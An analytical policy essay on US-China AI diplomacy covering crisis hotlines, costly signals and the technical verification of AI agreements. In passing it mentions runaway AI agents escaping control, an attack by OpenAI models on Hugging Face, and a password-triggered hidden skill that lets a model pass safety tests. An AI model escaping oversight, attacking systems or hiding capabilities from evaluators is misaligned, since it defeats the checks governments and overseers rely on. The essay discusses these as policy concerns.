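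Leaders first used the hotline between Washington and Moscow in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, the United States sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the planes were going to investigate. Without the message, Soviet commanders could have thought the United States was entering the war. Kosygin replied that he had passed the information to Egypt.

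Johnson's 1967 hotline message resembles one about a runaway AI agent, because it explained an action that looked hostile. But his message was easier to believe, because Soviet forces in the area could watch the planes, and if the planes had attacked Egypt, everyone would have known within hours that he had lied. Outsiders can't watch an agent in the same way. The hotline also worked because both leaders wanted to stay out of the war, and because operators had tested it constantly for almost four years before anyone needed it.

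American and Soviet ships and aircraft followed each other closely and sometimes practised attacks on each other. In May 1967, the American destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement required captains to keep clear of each other's formations, signal their intentions and stop aiming guns or missiles at each other in mock attacks. Each navy sent complaints through its attaché in the other's capital, and officers from both met every year to review them.

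Dangerous incidents became less common. The agreement gave captains rules to follow before anything went wrong, and sailors on both sides benefited personally from fewer collisions. Naval officers also ran the meetings quietly, kept wider Cold War disputes out of them, and continued to hold them after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. An AI version would need rules for testing agents as well as a channel for reporting escapes. It would be harder to enforce because a government often cannot tell who is running an agent, whereas the navies could photograph each other's ships.

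### When China did not answer

The United States and China reached a maritime agreement in January 1998, but it mainly committed them to hold meetings. It did not tell pilots or captains how to behave, and it did not set up an emergency line. The two governments also disagreed about its purpose. American officers wanted to discuss how to make encounters near China safer, while Chinese officers objected to American surveillance there.

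On 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan without permission. US diplomats and officers tried to telephone their Chinese counterparts but could not get answers in the first hours. The two governments then disagreed about which plane had hit the other. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, until the United States delivered a letter that said it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without permission. Officers did not meet under the maritime agreement to discuss the collision until September.

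After a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, the Chinese officials who received American calls probably lacked the authority to say anything before their leaders had agreed on a position. Those leaders depended on reports from the same armed forces whose pilot had died. A duty officer for AI incidents in Beijing could easily be in the same position after a breach at a utility. It would help if the two governments agreed in advance that a duty officer may acknowledge a message and answer factual questions without accepting blame.

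After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina on 4 February 2023, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe. Beijing openly refused, and China's defence ministry later said that the American use of force had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

China had already called the incident an accident, saying the balloon was a civilian weather airship that had blown off course. American officials rejected this because they had identified surveillance equipment on board, although they later concluded that winds might have pushed it off its intended route. China's claim about the wind was probably true, but it was less credible because it came with a false claim about the balloon's purpose. A government that reports a runaway AI agent but hides what the agent was built to do also risks being disbelieved.

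The political refusal fits a longer pattern. In the military section of Huang and colleagues' article, published nine months after the balloon incident, Isaac Kardon wrote that Beijing had historically withheld defence contacts to show displeasure, then offered to restore them as a concession. He called it a "heroic assumption" that the Chinese armed forces would answer the phone in a crisis. He also doubted that calls could prevent deliberate escalation, and thought another collision like the one in 2001 would be almost impossible to de-escalate.

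Kardon's doubts are well founded, but the AI channel could avoid one cause of the refusals. Austin's request required a Chinese minister to agree to a conversation that the public would hear about, whereas a duty officer can read a written alert without anyone's agreement, even while the government remains publicly angry. The two sides could test such a line every day, as Washington and Moscow did. The tests would show whether messages arrived and someone was there to read them, though they would not force Beijing to reply in a crisis.

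The maritime meetings have meanwhile become more useful. The two armed forces added rules of behaviour for encounters at sea in 2014 and in the air in 2015. At a meeting in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, officers reviewed how well both sides had followed these rules, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). They also agreed on topics for 2027.

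### The military memorandum

The two militaries have been working on a separate memorandum about crisis communication and prevention. Before Xi's visit to Washington, they discussed how to improve their channels, according to The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026). On 26 September, Xinhua reported that they had agreed to sign the memorandum as soon as possible.

US and Chinese officers and defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon official responsible for China, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei led the Chinese side. They discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*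 (2026) gives the Chinese account, which describes an "in-depth exchange of views" on avoiding miscalculation. Neither account mentions a signed agreement.

By mid-November the two sides were still negotiating. The Russian magazine Profile, citing the South China Morning Post, reported in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026) that disagreements inside the US administration had slowed the work. Both sides had hoped to reach an agreement before the Shenzhen summit. At a three-way meeting there with Trump and Russia's president on 19 November, Xi was still calling for crisis communication mechanisms. No public record shows that the two armed forces had signed the memorandum by early December.

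Neither side has published a draft, so outsiders cannot tell whether it covers AI or requires anyone to answer a call. It also matters whether the two new lines are connected. If the hypothetical accident in Nanjing happened during a naval confrontation, the American explanation might reach a Chinese technology official while a cyber unit was already preparing to retaliate. Someone would have to pass the message to the commanders in time, and neither government has said who.

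## Whether each side can believe the other's promises

On 8 September 2026, Bessent ruled out a pause in AI development, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). A Chinese promise to pause would hardly have changed his mind, since a government planning to race ahead in secret would make the same promise. Officials in Beijing have equal reason to doubt an American promise. Premise 3 requires each side to believe the other enough for agreements to matter, so it depends on what a government can offer beyond a promise.

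### When words are enough

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Beijing would honour a pause. If an honest Beijing and a deceitful one would both promise to pause, the promise leaves that estimate at 50 percent. But suppose an honest government would take some expensive step 90 percent of the time, and a deceitful one only 30 percent. If Washington sees Beijing take that step, it should raise its estimate to 75 percent, which is above the two-thirds at which restraint became the better choice in the earlier example.

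A step of this kind is a costly signal, an act that a state with hostile aims would lose too much by imitating. An example shows the importance of Kydd's condition that trustworthy states will risk more for cooperation. Suppose an honest state gains 6 from being believed and a deceiver gains 4. If taking the step means losing 3, both states would take it, so it reveals nothing. If it means losing 5, only the honest state would take it.

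AI may reverse those gains. A deceiver whose rival stands still could take a decisive lead, so being believed might be worth 8 to it. It would then accept any loss that an honest state would accept, and the only useful signals would be those that hurt a deceiver more than an honest state. Gorbachev's offer to remove the forces that most threatened the West was such a signal, because a state that does not plan to attack loses little by giving up the means to do so. In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes found strong laboratory support for the direction of the effects that Kydd predicted, although their volunteers faced much lower stakes than states do.

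Non-binding promises can still help when both sides want to avoid the same outcome. If two ships are heading towards each other and one captain radios that he will turn right, the other can believe him, because a lie could sink both ships.

In their 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, the US and China each said they would keep humans in control. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, point out that neither country kept humans in control because the other did. Each thought it wise anyway, and the two governments negotiated only when and where to say so. MacCarthy and Schonander want the AI talks to proceed the same way, with parallel steps and no bargaining. This requires little trust, but it also does little to restrain either government, since each does only what it would have done alone.

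The Center for American Progress similarly argues that the Chinese Communist Party should fear a runaway American model, because nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. Chinese officials ought to believe an American warning about that danger, unless they suspect it is really meant to slow them down. The center suggests a technical briefing on the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, with time for Chinese questions. This would be better than a speech because Chinese engineers could compare OpenAI's account with Hugging Face's own records.

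Promises are also more believable when companies act on them. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* describes how a leader can show good faith just by announcing an intention to cooperate, if competing firms then make expensive changes because they expect cooperation. For example, if American chip firms built factories to serve Chinese customers after Washington promised steady rules, breaking that promise would hurt those firms and anger their workers. So far the AI talks have given companies little to invest in, and they have little time to invest before the truce expires on 10 January.

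### What a signal would cost a deceiver

Beijing has hinted at the evidence it wants. Before the September talks, China Central Television demanded in a post, quoted by the Center for American Progress, that the United States first prove its rules work "equally" against its own companies. The post named Anthropic and called for third-party audits.

The center replies that much of this is already happening. In June, Washington imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Fable 5 was off the market for weeks. OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6, and an Illinois law will require outside audits of frontier developers from 2028. These measures cost American companies money, and a government that cared only about winning might have avoided them. However, the June order restricted foreign access, and a government that wanted to keep its best models from China would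 have issued the same order, so Chinese officials could reasonably learn very little from it.

Other possible signals vary in how hard they are to fake:

| Step | Cost to a state that means it | Cost to a deceiver |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety tests | Some embarrassment | Little, because it chooses which results to publish |
| Delay a public release | Lost sales | Lost sales, but it can still use the model in secret |
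| Pause a training run | Lost time | Nothing, if it secretly continues |
| Ease a chip rule | A stronger rival, if the rival proves hostile | The same risk, plus the advantage it wanted to keep |
| Admit inspectors | Some secrets | The same secrets, and probably exposure |

The Center for American Progress recommends publishing research on how to control AI even if China does not reciprocate, because Chinese developers could use it to make their models safer. That is a good reason to publish, but publication reveals little about American intentions, because even a government determined to beat China would benefit from safer Chinese models.

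A delayed release can even alarm the other side. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the company's project to help others repair their systems has grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and its chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Americans could see a company giving up sales for the sake of safety, while Chinese officials could see a rival country with sole use of a tool that finds flaws in software they also run. A list of the flaws in Chinese products would probably have reassured them more than the delay did, and Anthropic could have supplied one without giving anyone in China the model.

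Easing chip controls would be the most convincing way for the US to signal that it is not trying to hold China back, because a government with that aim would be working against itself. But easing them would also badly hurt a sincere US government if China turned out to be hostile, and few people in Washington think reassurance is worth this risk. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep chips out of the talks and oppose trading them for limits on China's open models. Licensing the second-tier H200 chip was a weaker signal, because Chinese buyers could suspect that it was meant to keep them dependent on American suppliers.

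Inspection is different because what a country stands to lose depends directly on whether it is cheating. Any country that allows inspection gives up some privacy, but one that is cheating also risks exposure.

### How one country could check another's AI

Verification means checking, by technical or other means, whether a party is keeping an agreement. Advocates such as Amodo argue, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, that it would let both countries slow AI development without naively trusting each other.

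Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break verification into four questions. Did a country train and run its declared models in the way it says? Do those models have the properties the rules require? Can the country account for all the work done in its known data centres? Does it have any hidden data centres? A country that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest check, so three strong checks are of little use if the fourth is easy to evade.

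The available methods depend on what a government wants to check:

| What to check | Main methods | Do they exist? | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records, counts by inspectors | Partly | How much computing power a country has |
| Data centres | Satellite images, heat and power use, spying | Yes | Their size and location, which would help an attacker |
| Training runs | Chip logs, network taps, power sensors | Mostly proposals | Possibly the code, data and weights |
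| Model tests | Ordinary access, or a neutral data centre for secret models | For public models only | The model's weaknesses and the examiner's questions |
| Military use | Hardware inspections, sealed logs | Proposals | Weapon designs and operations |

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten methods into three groups by how much consent they need. A country can use the first group, which includes satellite imagery and monitoring of power use, on its own. The second requires access for inspectors, and the third requires agreements about special hardware. Finding a large data centre is relatively easy, but satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside are training a model to design weapons or to help people shop.

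Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks to answer that harder question. Three are technical:

- **Chip security features.** The chip itself keeps a record of what it ran. Some chips already have related features, but a determined state could probably get around them today.
- **Network taps.** Devices copy the traffic between chips, and a trusted computer checks whether it fits the declared work. Engineers still have to develop suitable taps and ways to analyse what they collect.
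- **Power sensors.** A trusted computer repeats part of the declared work and estimates how much power all of it should have used. A large unexplained remainder suggests hidden work. This too needs more research.

The other three layers rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. These layers need no new technology, so governments could use them much sooner. A training run on thousands of chips involves many employees, and any of them might talk. But the value of these layers depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are, and a government can punish informers.

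Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more doubtful than Baker and colleagues about building new checks into chips. Manufacturers guard their designs, and nobody can confirm the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Chinese officials would have good reason to worry about hidden functions in an American chip that reported on its owner. Harack and colleagues prefer to put the checks in separate devices, which older factories could make and both countries could examine. They estimate that these devices might take only months to design and build.

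### How to check a secret without revealing it

Inspectors who could read a frontier model's weights could also steal them. Harack and colleagues describe a way around this problem that relies on a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters calculated from a file. The string does not reveal the file, but even a small change to the file would produce a different string. A check on an American model might go like this:

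1. Devices in an American data centre calculate a string for each model, program and data file used there, and send the strings to China.
2. American engineers later bring the files to a data centre in a third country, which both governments have inspected and both guard.
3. A computer there recalculates the strings. If they match, these are the files the American data centre used.
4. The computer applies the agreed rules and runs China's test questions, which the Americans cannot see.
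5. Only the verdict leaves the building, and the two governments wipe the computer's memory.

The same procedure would work for a Chinese model. It could reveal far less than an ordinary inspection, but no one is known to have built a site for it, and Harack and colleagues accept that the site's security problems have no publicly known solution. Each government would also have to be convinced that the other's secret questions were a safety test and not an attempt to extract the model.

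Human experts could help with ambiguous results, but no one can erase their memories of what they saw. Harack and colleagues consider having them live and work in isolation for years afterwards, but judge this unworkable in most cases.

Even if each side could perfectly check that the other had followed a rule, the check would be only as useful as the rule. A developer could train a model to show a dangerous skill only when someone entered a password, and the model would then pass a test that missed the skill, without anyone faking the result. Baker and colleagues treat writing rules that reduce danger as a separate, unsolved problem.

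Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could cover a few key data centres in about a year, and that a stronger system would take one to three years of intense work. Washington reportedly proposed something much weaker before the September talks. According to a Reuters report quoted by the Center for American Progress, American officials suggested that AI labs in both countries "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks.

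Nuclear inspection is the usual precedent for verifying AI agreements. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines how the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not divert nuclear technology to military purposes. The comparison works fairly well for chips, which inspectors can count, but badly for trained models, because a country can show inspectors one copy and keep another.

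### Why military use is harder to police

Suppose a government gains 3 if it cheats undetected, loses 2 if it is caught, and gets 0 if it complies. If *d* is the chance of detection, cheating is worth 3(1 − *d*) − 2*d* on average, or 3 − 5*d*. Cheating is therefore worse than complying only when *d* is above 3/5.

Checks on a large data centre could plausibly pass that threshold even if no single check is very reliable. Suppose network taps, power sensors and whistleblowers each have a 40 percent chance of exposing a forbidden training run. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 percent, so cheating would lose 0.9 on average.

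This changes if a side that wants to cheat can more easily build a hidden data centre. If that centre has only a 50 percent chance of being discovered, building it is worth 0.5, and checks on declared centres only move the violation to the hidden one. But a site with thousands of chips needs a lot of electricity, and construction crews and power companies would know about it.

If an agreement forbade using AI to choose targets, a navy could break it with an approved commercial model. Because the model is already trained, the navy might need only a few chips in a guarded room, and their power use could fall within any sensor's margin of error. Perhaps a dozen people would know, and the same chips might also be used for other work, such as summarising reports. Baker and colleagues limit most of their scheme to the use of thousands of chips over several months, partly because it would miss small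 uses like this.

Suppose a side gains 3 if it cheats undetected and suffers a penalty of 2 if caught. If the chance of detection is 20 percent, its expected gain from cheating is 2. To deter cheating by punishment alone, the penalty would have to rise to more than 12, so that 0.2 times the penalty exceeds 0.8 times 3. A government would be reluctant to threaten so large a penalty over a violation it might struggle to prove.

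More intrusive checks could raise the chance of detection, but armed forces have strong reasons to refuse them. Inspectors might confirm that the AI in a drone has no connection to its trigger, but they would also learn how the drone works, and the other side could use this knowledge to defeat it. Even after such an inspection, a distant computer could send the order to fire, or engineers could change the drone's software. Harack and colleagues expect that five years of serious effort would make rules on data centres verifiable, but think rules on AI weapons would remain only partly verifiable.

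One proposal that might suit the understandings on human control is for a weapon to record its decisions in a sealed log and immediately send out cryptographic commitments to those records. Its owner would reveal the log months or years later. The records would be hard to forge, and current operations would stay secret. But the log could not show whether an officer had time to think before pressing the button. For now, promises about military AI are credible mainly to the extent that each government wants human control for its own reasons.

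### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

The United States and China have already made a promise about conduct that is easy to hide. On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. The promise covered trade secrets and other confidential business information, but not spying on governments and armies, which both countries continued.

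The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*, senior officials would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side responded. The reviews therefore covered cooperation between investigators, and nobody was responsible for measuring whether the theft had stopped.

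Obama wanted evidence before he would trust Xi's promise about hacking. "The question now is, are words followed by actions?" he asked beside Xi, according to the Public Papers of the Presidents' *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). He added that sanctions on hackers remained available. Obama accepted Xi's point that he could not guarantee the behaviour of every one of 1.3 billion people. The point was fair, but it could also let a government blame private citizens for work it had ordered.

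Early measurements looked very good. The American security firm FireEye tracked 72 groups it believed worked from China or for Chinese interests, and counted more than 70 intrusions by them in April 2014 but fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that American security executives and government advisers said China appeared to be abiding by its pledge.

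The timing weakens that conclusion. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. It credits Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, his campaign against corruption, public exposure of Chinese hackers, and American pressure. The United States had charged five Chinese officers with commercial hacking in May 2014 and was preparing sanctions shortly before the summit. FireEye concluded that the agreement was "one point" among changes that had been under way for years.

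FireEye could count only the intrusions it saw, mostly on its customers' networks, so it could not tell whether hackers had stopped or become better at hiding. Its analysts also continued to find Chinese activity, with 13 groups breaking into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. At one American technology company, a group collected files on navigation software. Such files could help a missile designer or a commercial competitor, but the promise covered only commercial use. An outsider would have to know who eventually used the files to tell whether China had broken its word.

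American officials were cautious too. NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* quotes a senior Obama administration official who was not ready to say China was fully complying. The official did say that a second round of talks had gone well, and that China had sent senior leaders even after the US homeland security secretary had to withdraw.

By 2018 the American view had hardened. Rob Joyce of the NSA said that November that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement and that its behaviour had worsened over the past year, according to C4ISRNET's *What happens when the US-China cyber agreement isn't working* (2018). He also said that the number of attacks had fallen "dramatically" since the agreement, as VentureBeat's *U.S. accuses China of violating cyber espionage agreement* reported. Less than two weeks later, the US Trade Representative's *Update Concerning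 China's Acts, Policies and Practices Related to Technology Transfer* (2018) alleged that Chinese theft was becoming more frequent and more sophisticated.

China denied any role in the hacking, Asia Times reported. Its Commerce Ministry had called the American trade investigation "irresponsible" and "not objective" when it began in August 2017. In September 2018, the Chinese government dismissed the findings in a 71-page paper and accused Washington of "trade bullyism". In these replies, China disputed what it was accused of doing but did not claim a right to steal trade secrets. It had also repeated the promise to other countries, including Australia in 2017, according to CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018). CNAS warned that the promise was ambiguous enough to leave it unclear whether some acts would violate it.

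One possible explanation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), is that Beijing never meant to stop the hacking and only wanted to avoid getting caught. The later allegations fit this explanation, but they also fit a less deliberate change of course. In the detection example, the loss of 2 deters cheating only if a government can avoid it by keeping its promise. By late September 2018, the United States had imposed tariffs on about $250 billion of Chinese goods, for reasons that included investment rules and licensing as well as hacking. Chinese officials who expected punishment whatever their hackers did had less reason to restrain them. The trade investigation began before the period in which Joyce saw behaviour erode, but this timing does not prove that the expectation of punishment contributed to the change.

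The 2015 promise between Obama and Xi on hacking, backed by a threat of sanctions, probably helped for a while. Violations were also easier to detect than they would be under an AI agreement. Hackers leave traces on their victims' computers, so American companies could look for violations without Beijing's permission. A secret training run or a navy's private use of a model leaves no traces on the other country's networks.

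## Whether cooperation can last while the rivalry continues

Premise 4 requires the two governments to keep cooperating on AI even after one pulls well ahead or a summit goes badly. This cooperation is limited to particular problems where both gain. The two governments still compete everywhere else, and neither has to expect the wider relationship to improve.

Détente is broader than limited cooperation. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union tried to ease their rivalry as a whole through arms limits, more trade and regular summits. A settlement removes the dispute. The 1990 treaty on German reunification, for example, settled a question that had divided the two blocs since 1945. In Richardson's terms, a settlement lowers grievance and détente weakens reactions in general. Limited cooperation only makes certain events, such as an AI agent's escape, less likely to set off a reaction.

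In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) treats the AI dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, not arms control, because they would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance of power, and they come with no enforcement. A government therefore gives up little by keeping such measures when relations worsen, or by suspending them to show anger.

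### What Cold War rivals did together

In the early 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone without the code from setting them off. American officials wanted Soviet weapons to have locks too, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could kill Americans. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that the United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union. This was not a trade, because the United States, which led in the technology, gained from a safer rival whether or not it got anything back.

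Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, compared American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. The idea of a lock on a nuclear weapon is easy to explain without revealing how the weapon works. But according to the summary of Ding's findings in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), sharing complex safety technology requires close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

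Some AI safety practices are easy to share. Any laboratory can copy a rule that staff must disconnect a test machine from the internet. But training a model not to deceive its operators is an unsolved problem, and engineers who worked on it together would learn a lot about each other's models.

The two superpowers also worked together to keep nuclear weapons from other countries. The first American proposal, the Baruch Plan of 1946, would have put nuclear technology under international control, but the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was much more successful, although the two countries were then backing opposite sides in Vietnam. It did not require either to give up weapons, and both wanted fewer nuclear powers. The Council on Foreign Relations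 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* raises the treaty as a possible model for AI. But China, which already had the bomb, stayed out of the treaty until 1992 and long criticised it as unfair.

Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, draws a gloomier lesson in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He writes that nuclear negotiations with Moscow produced nothing substantive until the Cuban missile crisis. Nine months later the two countries signed the hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Chinese leaders have never had a comparable scare. McGuire's claim about the negotiations is slightly too strong, since both superpowers had signed a 1959 treaty that banned nuclear explosions in Antarctica. But neither much wanted to test weapons there, so that promise was about as easy to make as the one Biden and Xi made in Lima.

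The record of nuclear cooperation between the United States and China is mixed. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that this cooperation followed the political opening of the early 1970s, when China was a latecomer eager to learn and the United States was eager to resume contact. In 1999 a congressional committee accused China of stealing warhead designs, and joint work between the weapons laboratories ended. The two governments opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. Their rivalry has since derailed official work on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that helps to run unofficial talks. Experts met at the centre in July 2026. Such meetings can therefore continue after official cooperation stops, but the experts cannot carry out the governments' joint work themselves.

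### Which conditions hold for AI

| | Nuclear weapons | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the technology | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| How quickly it changes | Over years | Over months |
| What a newcomer needs | Scarce material and large plants | Many chips to train a frontier model, but only a download to use an open one |
| Civilian value | High for reactors, almost none for warheads | High for the same models that pose the danger |
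| Do both rivals want to keep it from others? | Yes | For weapons skills, but not for models in general |

The comparison with nuclear non-proliferation works best before a model is released. Advanced chips resemble enriched uranium because few firms can make them and a frontier developer needs a great many. After an open-weight release, there is no longer a scarce ingredient to control. An AI non-proliferation agreement would therefore have to act much earlier than a nuclear one, and against companies that earn money or win users by spreading their models.

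Private ownership also complicates the choice of negotiators. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries between the people who can evaluate frontier models and the people who have power over them. CAISI has the most testing expertise in the US government but cannot stop a release. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director after four days because of earlier work for Anthropic. China also has no agency with a clear mandate to judge frontier risks. The Geneva talks involved diplomats and White House staff without such an agency behind them, and the channel did not survive the change of administration. Cooperation can lapse in this way even if neither government decides to end it.

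AI changes so quickly that an agreement naming a particular skill or model size may be out of date within a year. Agreements on procedures, such as whom to call after a model escapes, are less affected. The nuclear precedent also applies most closely to the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons. Asia Society reports that since April 2024 the US nuclear security agency and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for the ability to help with nuclear and radiological weapons. The US government has both the expertise and the authority in this area.

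### When a quarrel over Taiwan stops talks on climate

A government uses linkage when it makes progress on one issue depend on another. On 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled three sets of military talks. It also suspended climate talks and cooperation against drugs and cross-border crime.

Beijing saw a visit by such a senior American as support for Taiwan's separation from China. The year before, Foreign Minister Wang Yi had told the US climate envoy, John Kerry, that climate cooperation could not remain an oasis in a desert. Washington replied that Congress decides its own travel, that American policy on Taiwan had not changed, and that stopping climate talks punished the whole world.

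In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan, which it said had damaged the political atmosphere. The State Department accused China of following Russia in making arms control depend on the rest of the relationship, and warned that this raised the risk of an arms race. Each position has some logic, since a government that cares most about Taiwan will use whatever leverage it has, while one that fears accidents will want to protect the talks that prevent them.

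The United States has also held up diplomacy because of other disputes, though American officials object to such linkage mainly when China uses it. President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to put aside an arms treaty after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing over the Chinese balloon in 2023.

These interruptions ended, but slowly. Climate talks resumed after about three months, the defence policy talks after 17 and the maritime safety meetings after 20. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing AI dialogue modelled on those maritime meetings. They conclude that such talks can last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. But China cancelled the maritime meetings in 2022, so they are better evidence that talks can restart than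 that they can continue through a crisis. A 20-month gap would do limited harm to an exchange of testing methods but would defeat the purpose of an incident channel.

Disputes in other areas do not always disrupt cooperation on AI. Biden and Xi reached their understanding on nuclear weapons four months after China suspended arms-control talks. In November 2026, the two countries' armed forces held their maritime meeting in Shanghai just after the new American chip rule. But no public record shows that the round of AI talks due that month took place, so the evidence from late 2026 is mixed.

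Linking AI to other issues can also make an agreement stronger. If breaking an AI agreement gains a government 3 and ends talks worth 2 to it, the government will break it. If the breach would also end a trade truce worth 4, the government would lose 6 and will comply. But linkage also exposes the AI talks to quarrels over other issues. If AI, trade and Taiwan each have an independent 20 percent chance of causing a serious quarrel in a given year, and a quarrel over any of them ends the AI talks, the chance that the talks survive the year falls from 80 percent to 0.8³, or about 51 percent. Linkage therefore suits agreements that a government is tempted to break, but does more harm than good to an incident channel, which neither side gains much by breaking.

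### Chips in exchange for safety

In the most ambitious form of linkage, the United States would ease its chip controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety. The argument for this trade is that China wants chips more than anything the AI talks now offer, and that the United States cannot expect it to accept burdensome restraints in exchange for shared good practice in testing.

Many American specialists who favour talks reject the trade. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that Washington turned it down in 2024 and should do so again, and considers a broad détente over AI unrealistic and undesirable. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues that safety work is too complex for a government to do well as a "half-hearted concession", and would walk away from talks if Chinese officials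 wanted to discuss only chips.

Another problem is that the seller has nothing left to withhold once the chips arrive, while the buyer's restraint has to continue for years. Renting computing power through the cloud would partly solve this, because the American side could end access after a breach. A Chinese company that gained three times as much each year from access as it gave up in safety measures would have a reason to keep complying. But Beijing would have to accept that the American side could cut off the computing power, just when it is trying to escape dependence on American technology. The poor sales of the H200 also suggest that China would offer little restraint in return for anything short of the best chips. In November 2026 Washington instead tightened restrictions on remote access.

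### How much the talks should attempt

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, want technical experts from the two countries to discuss a short list of risks regularly, without bargaining. They think release restrictions or red lines should wait until the two sides have built some confidence. Sheehan calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer for its own reasons and tells the other enough to help. Sheehan suggests that Americans would probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made models 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable.

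Parallel work is more durable than a bargain because a laboratory that has adopted a better test will not drop it when a summit fails. But it does not oblige an unwilling government to do anything, and Sheehan admits that it may not be enough.

Paul Triolo, an industry analyst whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, would go further and have the governments define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation and model theft. The case for doing this early is that a red line is most useful before someone crosses it. MacCarthy and Schonander think the proposal is too ambitious for the next round. The two governments moved partly towards Triolo's position in September, when they agreed on a channel for crises before they had built much technical confidence, but they have not published any red lines.

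Chinese scholars have proposed a middle course of working issue by issue, which allows progress on one subject while another is stuck. Xiao proposes starting with threats from criminals and terrorists, and suggests that the two governments list infrastructure that nobody should attack and cyber operations that both consider unacceptable. Sun Chenghao would add cross-border dangers such as runaway AI agents to the existing understanding on nuclear weapons, according to aisafetychina. However, a list of forbidden targets would be hard to police, and both countries' intelligence services might want exceptions.

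Xiao also asks governments not to impose new restrictions just before a dialogue. A delay of a few weeks would do Washington little harm. But the two presidents planned four meetings in 2026 alone, so an administration that followed the advice strictly could hardly ever impose new restrictions.

The Center for American Progress argues that the two countries should discuss the speed of AI development itself. It cites an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies urged Washington to support efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Better testing alone will not create more time if control techniques take longer to develop than competition allows. The center wanted five results from September: an emergency line, a definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on pacing, open publication of research on controlling AI, and a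 joint presidential statement. The governments agreed to set up the emergency line and keep meeting, but produced nothing on pacing.

A definition that separates genuine security threats from mere technological competition might be the most productive item to revive. Chinese state television called for that distinction in a post before the talks. American officials could accept the principle, though the two sides would probably disagree about whether distillation or open weights count as security threats.

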